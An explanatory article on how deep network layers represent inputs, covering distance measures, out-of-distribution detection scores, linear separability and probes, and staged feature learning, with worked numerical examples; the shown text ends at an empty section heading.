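# Layer-by-layer representations in deep networks and their use in comparing new inputs with training data

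## Layers, representations and distances

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of the classes "cat", "dog" and "truck", through many simple steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. The lists between the input and the output are useful in themselves. Photographs of cats and dogs that overlap when compared as pixels often form separate groups in the later lists. Because every input gets a list of the same length at a given layer, anyone with access to the network can measure how far a new photograph's list is from those of the training photographs.

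### From pixels to class scores

A network with L layers is a composition of L functions, each applied to the result of the one before:

f(x) = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define the representation of an input x at layer l as the result of applying the first l functions in order, f_l( … f_1(x) ). The representation is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each number is an activation, the output of a single unit (or neuron) for that input. An input has one representation per layer, which many papers call an "embedding".

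The simplest kind of layer multiplies the incoming vector by a table of numbers, adds an offset to each result and replaces any negative value with zero. The numbers in the table and the offsets are the layer's weights. The last step is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Suppose the incoming vector is (2, 1) and the layer has two units, one that subtracts the second number from the first and one that subtracts the first from the second. The results are 1 and −1, so the representation after ReLU is (1, 0). Without ReLU or another nonlinear step, a stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can.

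The last layer of a classifier skips the zeroing and outputs one score per class, called a logit. The layer just before it is the penultimate layer, where most methods for comparing inputs start. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), which checks a prediction against training examples at every layer, instead uses "penultimate" for the layer that outputs the logits, because it counts the softmax (below) as a separate layer.

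The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program runs a labelled example through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. It then works out how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times over the whole dataset. The usual loss depends only on the final probabilities and has no term for distances between representations at any layer, so any useful geometry in the layers is a by-product of training.

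The probabilities come from the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and truck give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (which sum to 1.01 because of rounding). Logits of 104, 102 and 100 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Doubling the original logits to 8, 4 and 0 raises the probability of cat to 0.98. The probabilities always add up to one across the network's classes, with no entry for "none of these".

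### What counts as a layer's output

In real architectures a layer's output is often not a single vector, and someone has to make it one.

A convolutional network slides many small filters over an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The output is a stack of grids. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the last stack has 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers. One can flatten the stack by writing all 100,352 numbers in a row, or average each grid to get 2,048 numbers. ResNet-50 does the latter before its final layer. The choice affects which images count as close. Two images of the same cat, one with the cat on the left of the frame and one with it on the right, may be far apart after flattening but close after averaging.

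ResNet-50 is also a residual network. Its layers are grouped into small blocks, each with a residual connection that adds the block's input h to the result of its layers, g(h), so the block outputs h + g(h). Each block thus adds a correction to the vector it receives. This design made very deep networks trainable. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, dates networks of more than 1,000 layers to the arrival of such blocks in 2015. Researchers usually read the representation at the end of a block, after the addition, so "layer" in a paper about residual networks often means a block.

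A transformer, the design behind today's language models and many image models, cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or square patches of an image) and keeps one vector per token. Each block mixes information between these vectors through an operation called attention and then processes each vector further, with residual connections throughout. The output of a layer is therefore a table with one row per token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, has 196 rows, often plus an extra one used by the final classifier. Depending on the paper, the representation of an input may be that extra row, the last row or an average of all the rows.

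### Distances and neighbours

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity are two common ways to compare inputs when each is represented by one vector. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where u·v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

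k-nearest-neighbour classification is about as simple as machine learning gets. Store the labelled training examples, find the k closest to the new input, and take the majority label. The result can hang on the measure of closeness. Take a new input whose representation is (3, 4) and four training examples:

| Training example | Class | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (6, 8) | cat | 5.00 | 1.000 |
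| B = (8, 9) | cat | 7.07 | 0.997 |
| C = (4, 1) | dog | 3.16 | 0.776 |
| D = (5, 2) | dog | 2.83 | 0.854 |

The nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance is D, a dog, and the three nearest are D, C and A, so the vote is two to one for dog. The nearest by cosine similarity is A, a cat, and the three nearest are A, B and D, so the vote is two to one for cat.

The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity depends on whether vector length carries useful information. If it doesn't, one can divide every vector by its length, which makes the squared Euclidean distance equal to 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so both measures rank neighbours identically. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, scale penultimate representations to unit length before measuring anything. However, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*,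 found that images unlike the training data tend to produce shorter penultimate vectors than familiar images do, a difference that scaling to unit length removes.

A distance inside a layer also depends partly on a choice of scale that the network's behaviour does not determine. Suppose someone doubles the weights and offset that feed the first unit, and halves the weights that read from it in the next layer. With a ReLU, the network still computes the same output for every input, but every first coordinate in the table doubles. C is now 3.6 from the new input and D is 4.5 away, so the nearest neighbour has changed. Klabunde and colleagues classify such changes by what they preserve. Rotating all the representations preserves both Euclidean distances and angles, while shifting them all by a constant preserves only Euclidean distances. A general invertible linear map, of which this doubling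 is a simple case, preserves neither. Distances may still be informative in practice, but evidence is needed to show that they are.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines a distribution as OOD if some region contains almost all of its probability but almost none of the reference distribution's. For example, pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of animals.

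In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the network never learned, from covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the image looks different, for example because it is blurred or drawn as a cartoon. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because it still has a correct label among the known classes. In most benchmarks, then, "out-of-distribution" means "belongs to none of the training classes".

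Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data more than far-OOD inputs do. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues divide them by content, counting other everyday objects as near-OOD and handwritten digits and textures as far-OOD. For ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, they found no clear division by content and instead grouped datasets by how hard they were to detect. The finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD images is therefore partly built into the ImageNet-1K grouping. The distinction is also a loose convention. For example, the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as near-OOD for ImageNet, while Zhang and colleagues list it as far-OOD.

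A detector scores each input for how unusual it is, and two numbers summarise how well the scores separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

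Suppose five in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five OOD inputs score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The OOD input has the higher score in 23 of the 25 possible pairs, all except 5 against 7 and 6 against 7, so the AUROC is 0.92. For FPR95, the threshold has to accept all five in-distribution inputs, since four would be only 80%. A threshold of 7 does this but also accepts the OOD inputs at 5 and 6, so FPR95 is 0.40. If the in-distribution input at 7 is unusual enough to score 9.5 instead, AUROC falls to 0.84 and FPR95 doubles to 0.80. FPR95 changes more because it depends heavily on the highest-scoring in-distribution inputs, while AUROC averages over all pairs.

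Papers differ in which group they call "positive". *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, uses the term for in-distribution inputs, while version 1.5 uses it for OOD inputs. Switching the positive group doesn't change AUROC if the scores also change sign, but it does change FPR95. Read literally with OOD as positive, FPR95 would be the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, use the definition above, as most papers do.

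High benchmark scores are also somewhat less trustworthy when the detector was fitted using OOD examples from the same benchmark. Lee and Kang fitted a linear rule to penultimate representations, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and other image collections as the OOD data. The rule reached an AUROC of 0.945 on new images from an OOD collection used in fitting. On a collection not used in fitting, its AUROC fell to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that used no OOD data. The rule had mostly learned to identify which dataset an image came from.

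### What the softmax score leaves open

The obvious detector, proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), doesn't measure distances between representations. It takes the largest softmax probability and treats a low value as a warning. This probability is a poor measure of confidence, but it can still rank inputs usefully. The paper's classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, yet the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 0.90, because real digits mostly scored even higher.

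Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a ReLU network, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the top probability towards 1. Far enough out in any direction, the network is a single linear function plus a constant, so the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the input, and the softmax turns large gaps into probabilities near 1. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but an experiment in the same paper also found high confidence on unfamiliar images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, an average top probability of 0.80, compared with 0.95 for CIFAR-10 test images. Using the top probability to separate the two sets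 gave an AUROC of 0.85 and an FPR95 of 0.78, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Zhang and colleagues report that this baseline, with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, has an AUROC of 0.85 on far-OOD images and 0.76 on near-OOD ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from 655 pictures in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". They ran 21 detectors, some of which use distances between representations, on eight supervised classifiers. The best combination of detector and classifier still accepted 64.4% of the pictures at the 95% threshold.

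The softmax score is still useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues put its AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 across common image tests, with purpose-built methods typically adding only 0.01 to 0.05. It is even harder to beat at spotting wrong answers on ordinary inputs. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) checked whether predictions survived slight rotation, blur and other mild changes. On clean images, this check caught errors less well than the softmax score in every family of models they tested. Spotting errors is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs, however, because a familiar input such as a blurred cat may be hard to classify, while an unfamiliar one such as a house number may get a high softmax score.

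Representations from the layer before the softmax may also fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from training data. Pearce and colleagues attributed softmax's failures more to overlap than to extrapolation, because unfamiliar images often land among the training images in the penultimate layer. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network, which had never needed to tell dogs from cats, placed the dogs among the cats in the penultimate layer. A detector based on distance in that layer scored an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

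The penultimate layer is only one of many, however, and the top softmax probability is a single number, while each layer produces hundreds or thousands. That probability does not directly measure whether an input resembles the training data. Can the representations in the network's layers be used to measure this?

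## How successive layers make a linear decision possible

A classifier's logits are weighted sums of the penultimate activations plus offsets, so the boundary between any two classes is flat in the penultimate layer's space. Flat boundaries in pixel space separate cats from dogs poorly. The earlier layers therefore have to rearrange the inputs so that a flat boundary can separate the classes, and a problem with only four inputs can show how.

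### Four points and two ReLU units

The inputs to the XOR ("exclusive or") problem are the four pairs of zeros and ones. Class 1 contains the pairs whose numbers differ, (0,1) and (1,0), and class 0 contains (0,0) and (1,1). When the pairs are plotted as points, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. No straight line separates the classes, because the diagonals connecting the two points of each class cross at (0.5, 0.5), and that point would have to lie on both sides of the line. A straight line can classify at most three of the four inputs correctly, by cutting off one corner.

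The textbook *Deep Learning* solves the problem with one hidden layer of two units, an example that the lecture slides *feedforward network* reproduce:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

| Input | Class | Sums before ReLU | (h1, h2) | h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

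The rule "class 1 if h1 − 2·h2 is above 0.5" gets all four right, and it is linear in h1 and h2.

The weighted sums put the inputs on a single straight line, with class 1 in the middle and class 0 at both ends, so a linear rule still fails. ReLU then moves one point from (0, −1) to (0, 0). This bends the line at the class 1 point, so a straight boundary can now separate class 1 from class 0.

The hidden layer maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, (1, 0), so it is impossible to tell from that point which input produced it. The layer makes the classes linearly separable and loses only information that has no bearing on the class.

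### Less information, easier to use

Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone (in a residual network, this holds from block to block). For a label Y, an input X and successive representations R1, R2 and so on, the data processing inequality then gives

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;R1) ≥ I(Y;R2) ≥ …

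No layer can add information about the label, but a layer can make the existing information easier to extract. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) found that linear classifiers do better on later layers, and noted that this seems to conflict with the fact that layers can't add information. The two are consistent because mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. In the XOR network, with all four inputs equally likely, the input has 2 bits of information and the hidden layer keeps 1.5 of them. Both determine the label completely, so both hold the full 1 bit about it, but a linear rule can extract that bit only from the hidden layer.

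Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear rules followed by a softmax. The usable information is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With linear rules, the raw XOR inputs provide 0 usable bits, because the best linear predictor under log loss gives every input a probability of 50%. (A line that gets three inputs right pays too much for its confident mistake on the fourth.) The hidden layer provides 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example of the same effect. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information,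 but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain text.

Trained networks do seem to discard a good deal of information. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output, using a linear decoder on nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last in seven of the nine networks. Layers that compressed their input into fewer numbers lost more, and this compression predicted loss better than depth did. ResNet-50's expanding layers lost almost nothing at any depth. The recovery figures are lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more.

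But a network doesn't have to discard information to make classes linearly separable. In the XOR example, adding a third unit avoids the loss. If the layer outputs x1, x2 and h2, all four inputs stay distinct and the rule "x1 + x2 − 2·h2 is above 0.5" still works. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes an ImageNet classifier whose input can be reconstructed exactly from any layer before the final projection onto the classes. The network classified well, and its classes still became more linearly separable with depth.

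### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe measures how much of the class a linear rule can read from a given layer. It is a copy of the network's own last step, attached earlier:

p = softmax(W·r + b)

Here r is the layer's representation of an input, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b is a list of offsets. The researcher runs labelled examples through the network, stores their representations, and adjusts W and b to minimise the average of −log p for the correct class. The network's own weights stay fixed. This loss is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a bad result is unlikely to be due to failed optimisation. Finally, the researcher measures the error on examples not used in the fitting.

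The main practical problem with probes is their size. For 1,000 classes, a probe on the flattened last stack of ResNet-50 would need about 100 million weights, while one on the averaged version needs about 2 million. Some early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, have millions of activations, and Alain and Bengio found that a single probe there could take up gigabytes, more than the network itself. They averaged each grid for ResNet-50 and kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations per layer for Inception v3. They conceded that no choice was fair, because 1,000 is a quarter of the activations in the smallest layer but about 0.2% of those in one of the larger ones.

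Large probes also overfit. In d dimensions, a linear rule can produce any labelling of d + 1 points in general position. A two-class probe on 2,048 activations can therefore fit 2,049 photographs perfectly even if their labels are random. Using fewer activations or penalising large weights helps, but only testing on held-out examples shows whether the probe's rule generalises.

### The 2016 results

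Alain and Bengio fitted probes after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. At the input, the probe's error on validation images was 0.99, where guessing would give 0.999. It then fell almost without interruption:

| Blocks | Activations per probe | Probe error, block by block |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
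| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

Some of this decline may come from the growing number of activations. If the input was averaged too, the first probe received only three numbers, the picture's mean red, green and blue. But the number of activations can't explain the whole decline, because error also falls within each row, where that number is constant. Between blocks 7 and 8, the number doubles while the error rises slightly.

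Their second experiment used a small network for handwritten digits. Before training, when all weights were random, probe error already fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU. Random weighted sums followed by ReLU transform the data in many arbitrary nonlinear ways, and a linear rule can use some of them. A probe result on a trained network therefore means little without a comparison to the same network before training.

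### Scoring separability directly

A probe's error depends on how someone fitted it. Two other measures start from the geometry of the points.

*Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scores how well a linear rule can separate two classes. The method subtracts every point in one class from every point in the other, then looks for the direction along which the largest share of these differences have a positive component. That share is the score and, ties aside, equals the best AUROC that any linear function could reach for telling the classes apart. For the XOR inputs, the differences are (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0) and (−1,0). These form opposite pairs, so no direction gets more than half of them, and the score is 0.5. In the hidden layer, the differences are (1,0) and (−1,−1), twice each. All four have a positive component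 along (1,−2), the weights of the linear rule above, so the score is 1. Finding the best direction exactly is NP-hard and in practice too slow for large sets, so the paper uses an approximation.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, use a stricter measure. The boundary must keep every member of a target class on one side, and the score is

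s = 1 − (fewest outsiders on that side) / (members of the target class)

The score for XOR again goes from 0.5 to 1. More usefully, the paper proves that weighted sums and offsets cannot change this score as long as they keep distinct points distinct, because every flat boundary after such a step corresponds to a flat boundary before it. Any change must then come from the nonlinear step, which can separate more points or undo an existing separation.

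They tested this on a small vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In the first block, the method could certify 7 classes as perfectly separable from all the others just before the nonlinear step, and 177 just after it. From the third block on, it certified 177 both before and after the step. In the untrained network, the first block's counts were 0 before the step and about 65 after it. The method can miss a boundary that exists, so the other 23 classes may be separable too. These results cover only the training images, and a boundary that separates those perfectly may do much worse on new ones. Perfect separation of the training set is also a poor measure for comparing layers, since this network reached its highest count in the first block.

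### Whether separability has to rise

Alain and Bengio concluded from their experiments that linear separability increases monotonically with depth, which describes the networks they tested well. Doimo found much the same in ResNet-152, where probe accuracy on 300 ImageNet classes reached its maximum only at the end of the network. But training doesn't guarantee this pattern, since, as Alain and Bengio noted, the training objective doesn't include separability in the middle layers.

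A layer can also make a linearly separable class inseparable. Suppose an input has two bits, the class c and an irrelevant bit n, so the class is linearly separable from the start. If a layer outputs "c XOR n" and n, the class becomes the XOR of two activations, and no linear rule can compute it. The next layer can recover c, so the network's answers and loss need not be any worse.

There are also less artificial exceptions. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) covers networks made of logic gates instead of weighted sums. With random wiring, probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stopped improving after the early layers and then slowly declined. Accuracy rose throughout in a redesigned version whose deeper layers kept direct access to the input. Alain and Bengio also built a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a connection that let the signal bypass the first half.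 The network trained, but probes showed that the bypassed half contributed nothing.

In today's large vision transformers, the best features for a given task are often not at the output. The clearest case is *Perception Encoder* (2025), in which researchers at Meta trained a 50-layer image model to match pictures with their captions. When they fed its representations to a language model that answered questions about images and video, layer 47 gave an average score of 78.1, against 75.9 for layer 50. For charts, documents and other text in images, the gap was 65.9 to 56.6. For writing captions, which is close to what the model had trained on, the last layer was slightly better. The paper's explanation is that the final layers convert general features into the particular vector that caption matching needs. (These tests used a small nonlinear adapter and a language model, so they measure usefulness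 in a broader sense than linear separability.)

A probe can also do better inside a block than at its output. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) fitted more than 144,000 linear probes to vision and language models, reading eight different points within each block. A block's feedforward part widens the vector, applies a nonlinear step and narrows it again. Across 270 pairings of a vision model with a dataset, the best place to probe was just after that nonlinear step in 65% of cases, and the block's output in only 6%. The best location beat the final output by an average of 4.4 percentage points for a supervised vision transformer with 307 million weights, and by 1.7 for DINOv3, a newer model trained without labels. These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best location by its test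 accuracy. The best location was in the last block more often than in any other, so the gains are weaker evidence against using the final layers than they may seem. In the nine language models, the best layers were clearly earlier, between 50% and 70% of the way through.

*Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, offers a rough check on the proof about weighted sums. On CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise, the best probe accuracy over all layers was 59.95% before the widening step, which consists only of weighted sums, and 59.90% after it. After the nonlinear step, it was 63.35%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy also barely changed with the widening (92.20% before and 92.28% after), but it fell to 85.30% after the nonlinear step, so the nonlinear step can either raise or lower accuracy.

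In both papers, accuracy rose towards the last layers after the network was trained further on the target dataset. Without that training, accuracy peaked earlier when the images were very different from the model's original training images, which suggests that later layers discard features needed for other tasks. The 2016 pattern of steady improvement from layer to layer therefore holds best for a classifier tested on its own classes, which is also the usual setting for comparing a new input with training data.

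### What a probe can and cannot show

High probe accuracy has several possible causes, and only some of them are interesting.

The simplest problem is that probe accuracy gets too close to 1 to rank layers or checkpoints. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) used probes to follow a language model through training. On 164 contrasts, each between two sets of examples, median accuracy was 0.653 in the untrained model, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the end.

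A probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with a control task. Their probes labelled words with parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The representations can't contain these random labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

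| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe memorised far more than the linear probe without doing better at the real task, though the linear probe also memorised a lot. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

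In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that if the aim is to find out how much information a representation holds, the most accurate probe is always the right one, since a weaker probe only underestimates it. But by the data processing inequality, a representation never holds more information about the label than the original sentence does, so measuring that information may be pointless. They concluded that the field needed a proper definition of ease of extraction. This section concerns linear separability, which means that a flat boundary can separate the classes, so the probe should be linear. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present. For example, a linear probe fails on the raw XOR inputs even though they determine the class completely.

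A larger probe isn't reliably better in practice either. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used probes on the layers of a vision transformer to estimate how far away the things in a picture were. A linear probe with 769 parameters did best at layer 8, with an average error of 0.875 metres, compared with about 1.07 metres for an untrained network. At layer 12, the linear probe's error was 0.99 metres, while a nonlinear probe with 197,000 parameters overfitted and had an error of 1.26 metres.

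Control tasks guard against memorisation but not against confounds, which are other properties that vary with the one of interest. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished three kinds of reasoning in a language model with 100% accuracy at layer 32. The three sets of problems also differed in format, and this explained the entire result. Similarly, an image probe meant to detect cows might have learned to detect grass. The remedy is to vary the suspected confound separately. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for position in a chain of reasoning, which might have been enough to predict the labels. It shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher by 0.284 on average in one model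 and 0.263 in another, so they were detecting more than position.

Even a probe free of all these problems doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. If we added a unit to some layer that tracked the class perfectly, and set all its outgoing weights to zero, probe accuracy at that layer would rise to 100%, but the network's output wouldn't change for any input. Finding out whether a network relies on a feature requires an intervention, such as altering the representation along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes accordingly. In the reasoning study, causal tests of this general kind found no link between the geometry the probes had detected and the model's reasoning.

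Classes can be linearly separable even when examples of the same class lie far apart. For example, if one class has points at (0,1) and (10,1) and another has points at (0,0) and (10,0), a horizontal line separates them perfectly, but every point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class. A layer can therefore support perfect linear classification even when nearest-neighbour comparison fails, so researchers measure neighbourhoods separately.

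## Why networks build features in stages

One nonlinear layer is enough to make XOR linearly separable, but image classifiers have dozens of layers. When measured with probes, the classes usually become a little easier to separate after each layer. The usual explanation is that early layers detect simple patterns and later layers combine them into more complicated ones. Two experiments from 2014 did much to establish this explanation. Theorists have since worked out when learning a task in stages takes fewer examples than learning it all at once, and in 2026 they proved that deep networks can learn in stages under certain conditions.

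### Edges first, objects later

Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied which patterns activate individual units of an ImageNet classifier. They found the images that most activated each unit they examined, then ran the activation backwards through the network to highlight the pixels responsible. Units in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures, and those in the fourth and fifth to dog faces and whole objects.

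The highlighted pixels are weaker evidence than they look. Nie, Zhang and Patel showed in 2018 that this way of running a network backwards mostly reconstructs parts of the input image, regardless of what the network decides. The lists of most-activating images don't have this problem, but they show only what a unit responds to most strongly, and it may respond weakly to other things.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, 2014) tested whether features learned for one task work for another. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the other half. Copying one or two layers barely reduced accuracy, but copying more reduced it further. Accuracy also dipped when they froze the middle layers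 and retrained the rest on the *same* classes, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training. Specialisation therefore explains only part of the loss in the middle layers.

Newer vision models also progress less cleanly from general to specific features. Using probes, Odonnat and colleagues showed that features from the last block of these models often work best on other datasets.

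### A task with a known hierarchy

Nobody knows the true hierarchy of parts in a photograph, so *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial task whose hierarchy can be controlled. In its Random Hierarchy Model, a rule replaces the class label with a string of s symbols. Further rules replace each of those symbols with s symbols from a new vocabulary, and this repeats through L levels. By analogy, "dog" might become a face, a body and a background, and the face might become eyes, ears and a nose. The network receives only the final string and has to recover the label.

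Every label or symbol can be written in m equivalent ways, called synonyms. The rules that define the synonyms are random but fixed for a given task, and each input uses randomly chosen synonyms. No string is a synonym for two different symbols, so every input has exactly one label.

Take a task with 8 classes, 8 symbols per level, m = 4, pairs of symbols (s = 2) and L = 3:

| Level | Rewritten at this level | String afterwards | Versions per class |
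|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the label | 2 symbols | 4 |
| 2 | 2 symbols | 4 symbols | 4 · 4² = 64 |
| 3 | 4 symbols | 8 symbols | 64 · 4⁴ = 16,384 |

Each input involves 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among four synonyms, so there are 4⁷ versions per class and 131,072 inputs in all. But the task has only 96 rules, because each of the three levels has 8 symbols (or labels) with 4 synonyms each. A network that has learned which of the bottom level's 32 valid pairs are synonyms can replace each pair with one symbol, which shortens the string from 8 symbols to 4. Repeating this step leaves 2 symbols and then the label.

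In experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues found that the number of training examples a deep network needs is about

P* ≈ n_c · m^L

where n_c is the number of classes. They counted a task as learned when test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. For the example, the formula gives 8 · 4³ = 512 examples in total, or 64 per class, which is one in 256 of all possible inputs. A fourth level would raise the number of inputs per class to about a billion but the predicted need only to 2,048. By contrast, networks with a single hidden layer needed a sizeable share of all possible inputs, even in tasks with just two levels.

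To test whether deep networks group synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in an input and measured how far its representation moved, relative to the distance between two random inputs. Once the training set reached about P*, swapping synonymous pairs barely moved the representation at the second layer. Swaps one level up stopped having much effect from the third layer, and the pattern continued at higher levels. Two inputs with no symbols in common can therefore have nearly the same representation, which is one way that members of a class become more similar in deeper layers.

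The same mechanism leaves the representations of some unfamiliar inputs unconstrained. With 8 symbols there are 64 possible pairs, but the rules at each level use only 32. The other 32 never appear in the training data, so training doesn't directly determine how the network represents an input that includes one.

### How labels reveal synonyms

Although the labels describe whole inputs, a network can in principle learn which small parts are equivalent by counting. Synonyms stand for the same higher-level symbol, so they are equally good evidence for each class. Pairs that stand for different symbols usually differ as evidence, because the random rules make some symbols more common in some classes. A learner can thus group the pairs that appear in a given position by how often they occur with each class.

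With few examples, chance variation hides these differences. With v symbols per level, Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the relative size of the real differences (the signal) and of the chance variation (the noise) as

signal ≈ (m^L / mv)^(−1/2)

noise ≈ (P / (n_c · mv))^(−1/2)

where P is the number of training examples. The two are equal when P = n_c · m^L, the same formula that the experiments gave. In the example, mv is 32, so the signal is about 0.71. With 512 examples, each pair appears in a given position about twice per class, and the noise is also 0.71. With 5,120 examples it falls to 0.22. The derivation assumes that m is large, so for m = 4 the figure of 512 is a rough scale, not a sharp threshold.

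Hierarchy alone does not make a task learnable for a deep network. When Cagnetta and colleagues arranged the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class, deep networks failed, in some cases staying close to chance after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Parity, the simplest task of this kind, extends XOR to longer strings by testing whether the number of ones is odd. Knowing any two bits of a longer string does not help predict the answer without the rest, so training does not favor one intermediate feature over another.

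### What the 2026 proofs assume

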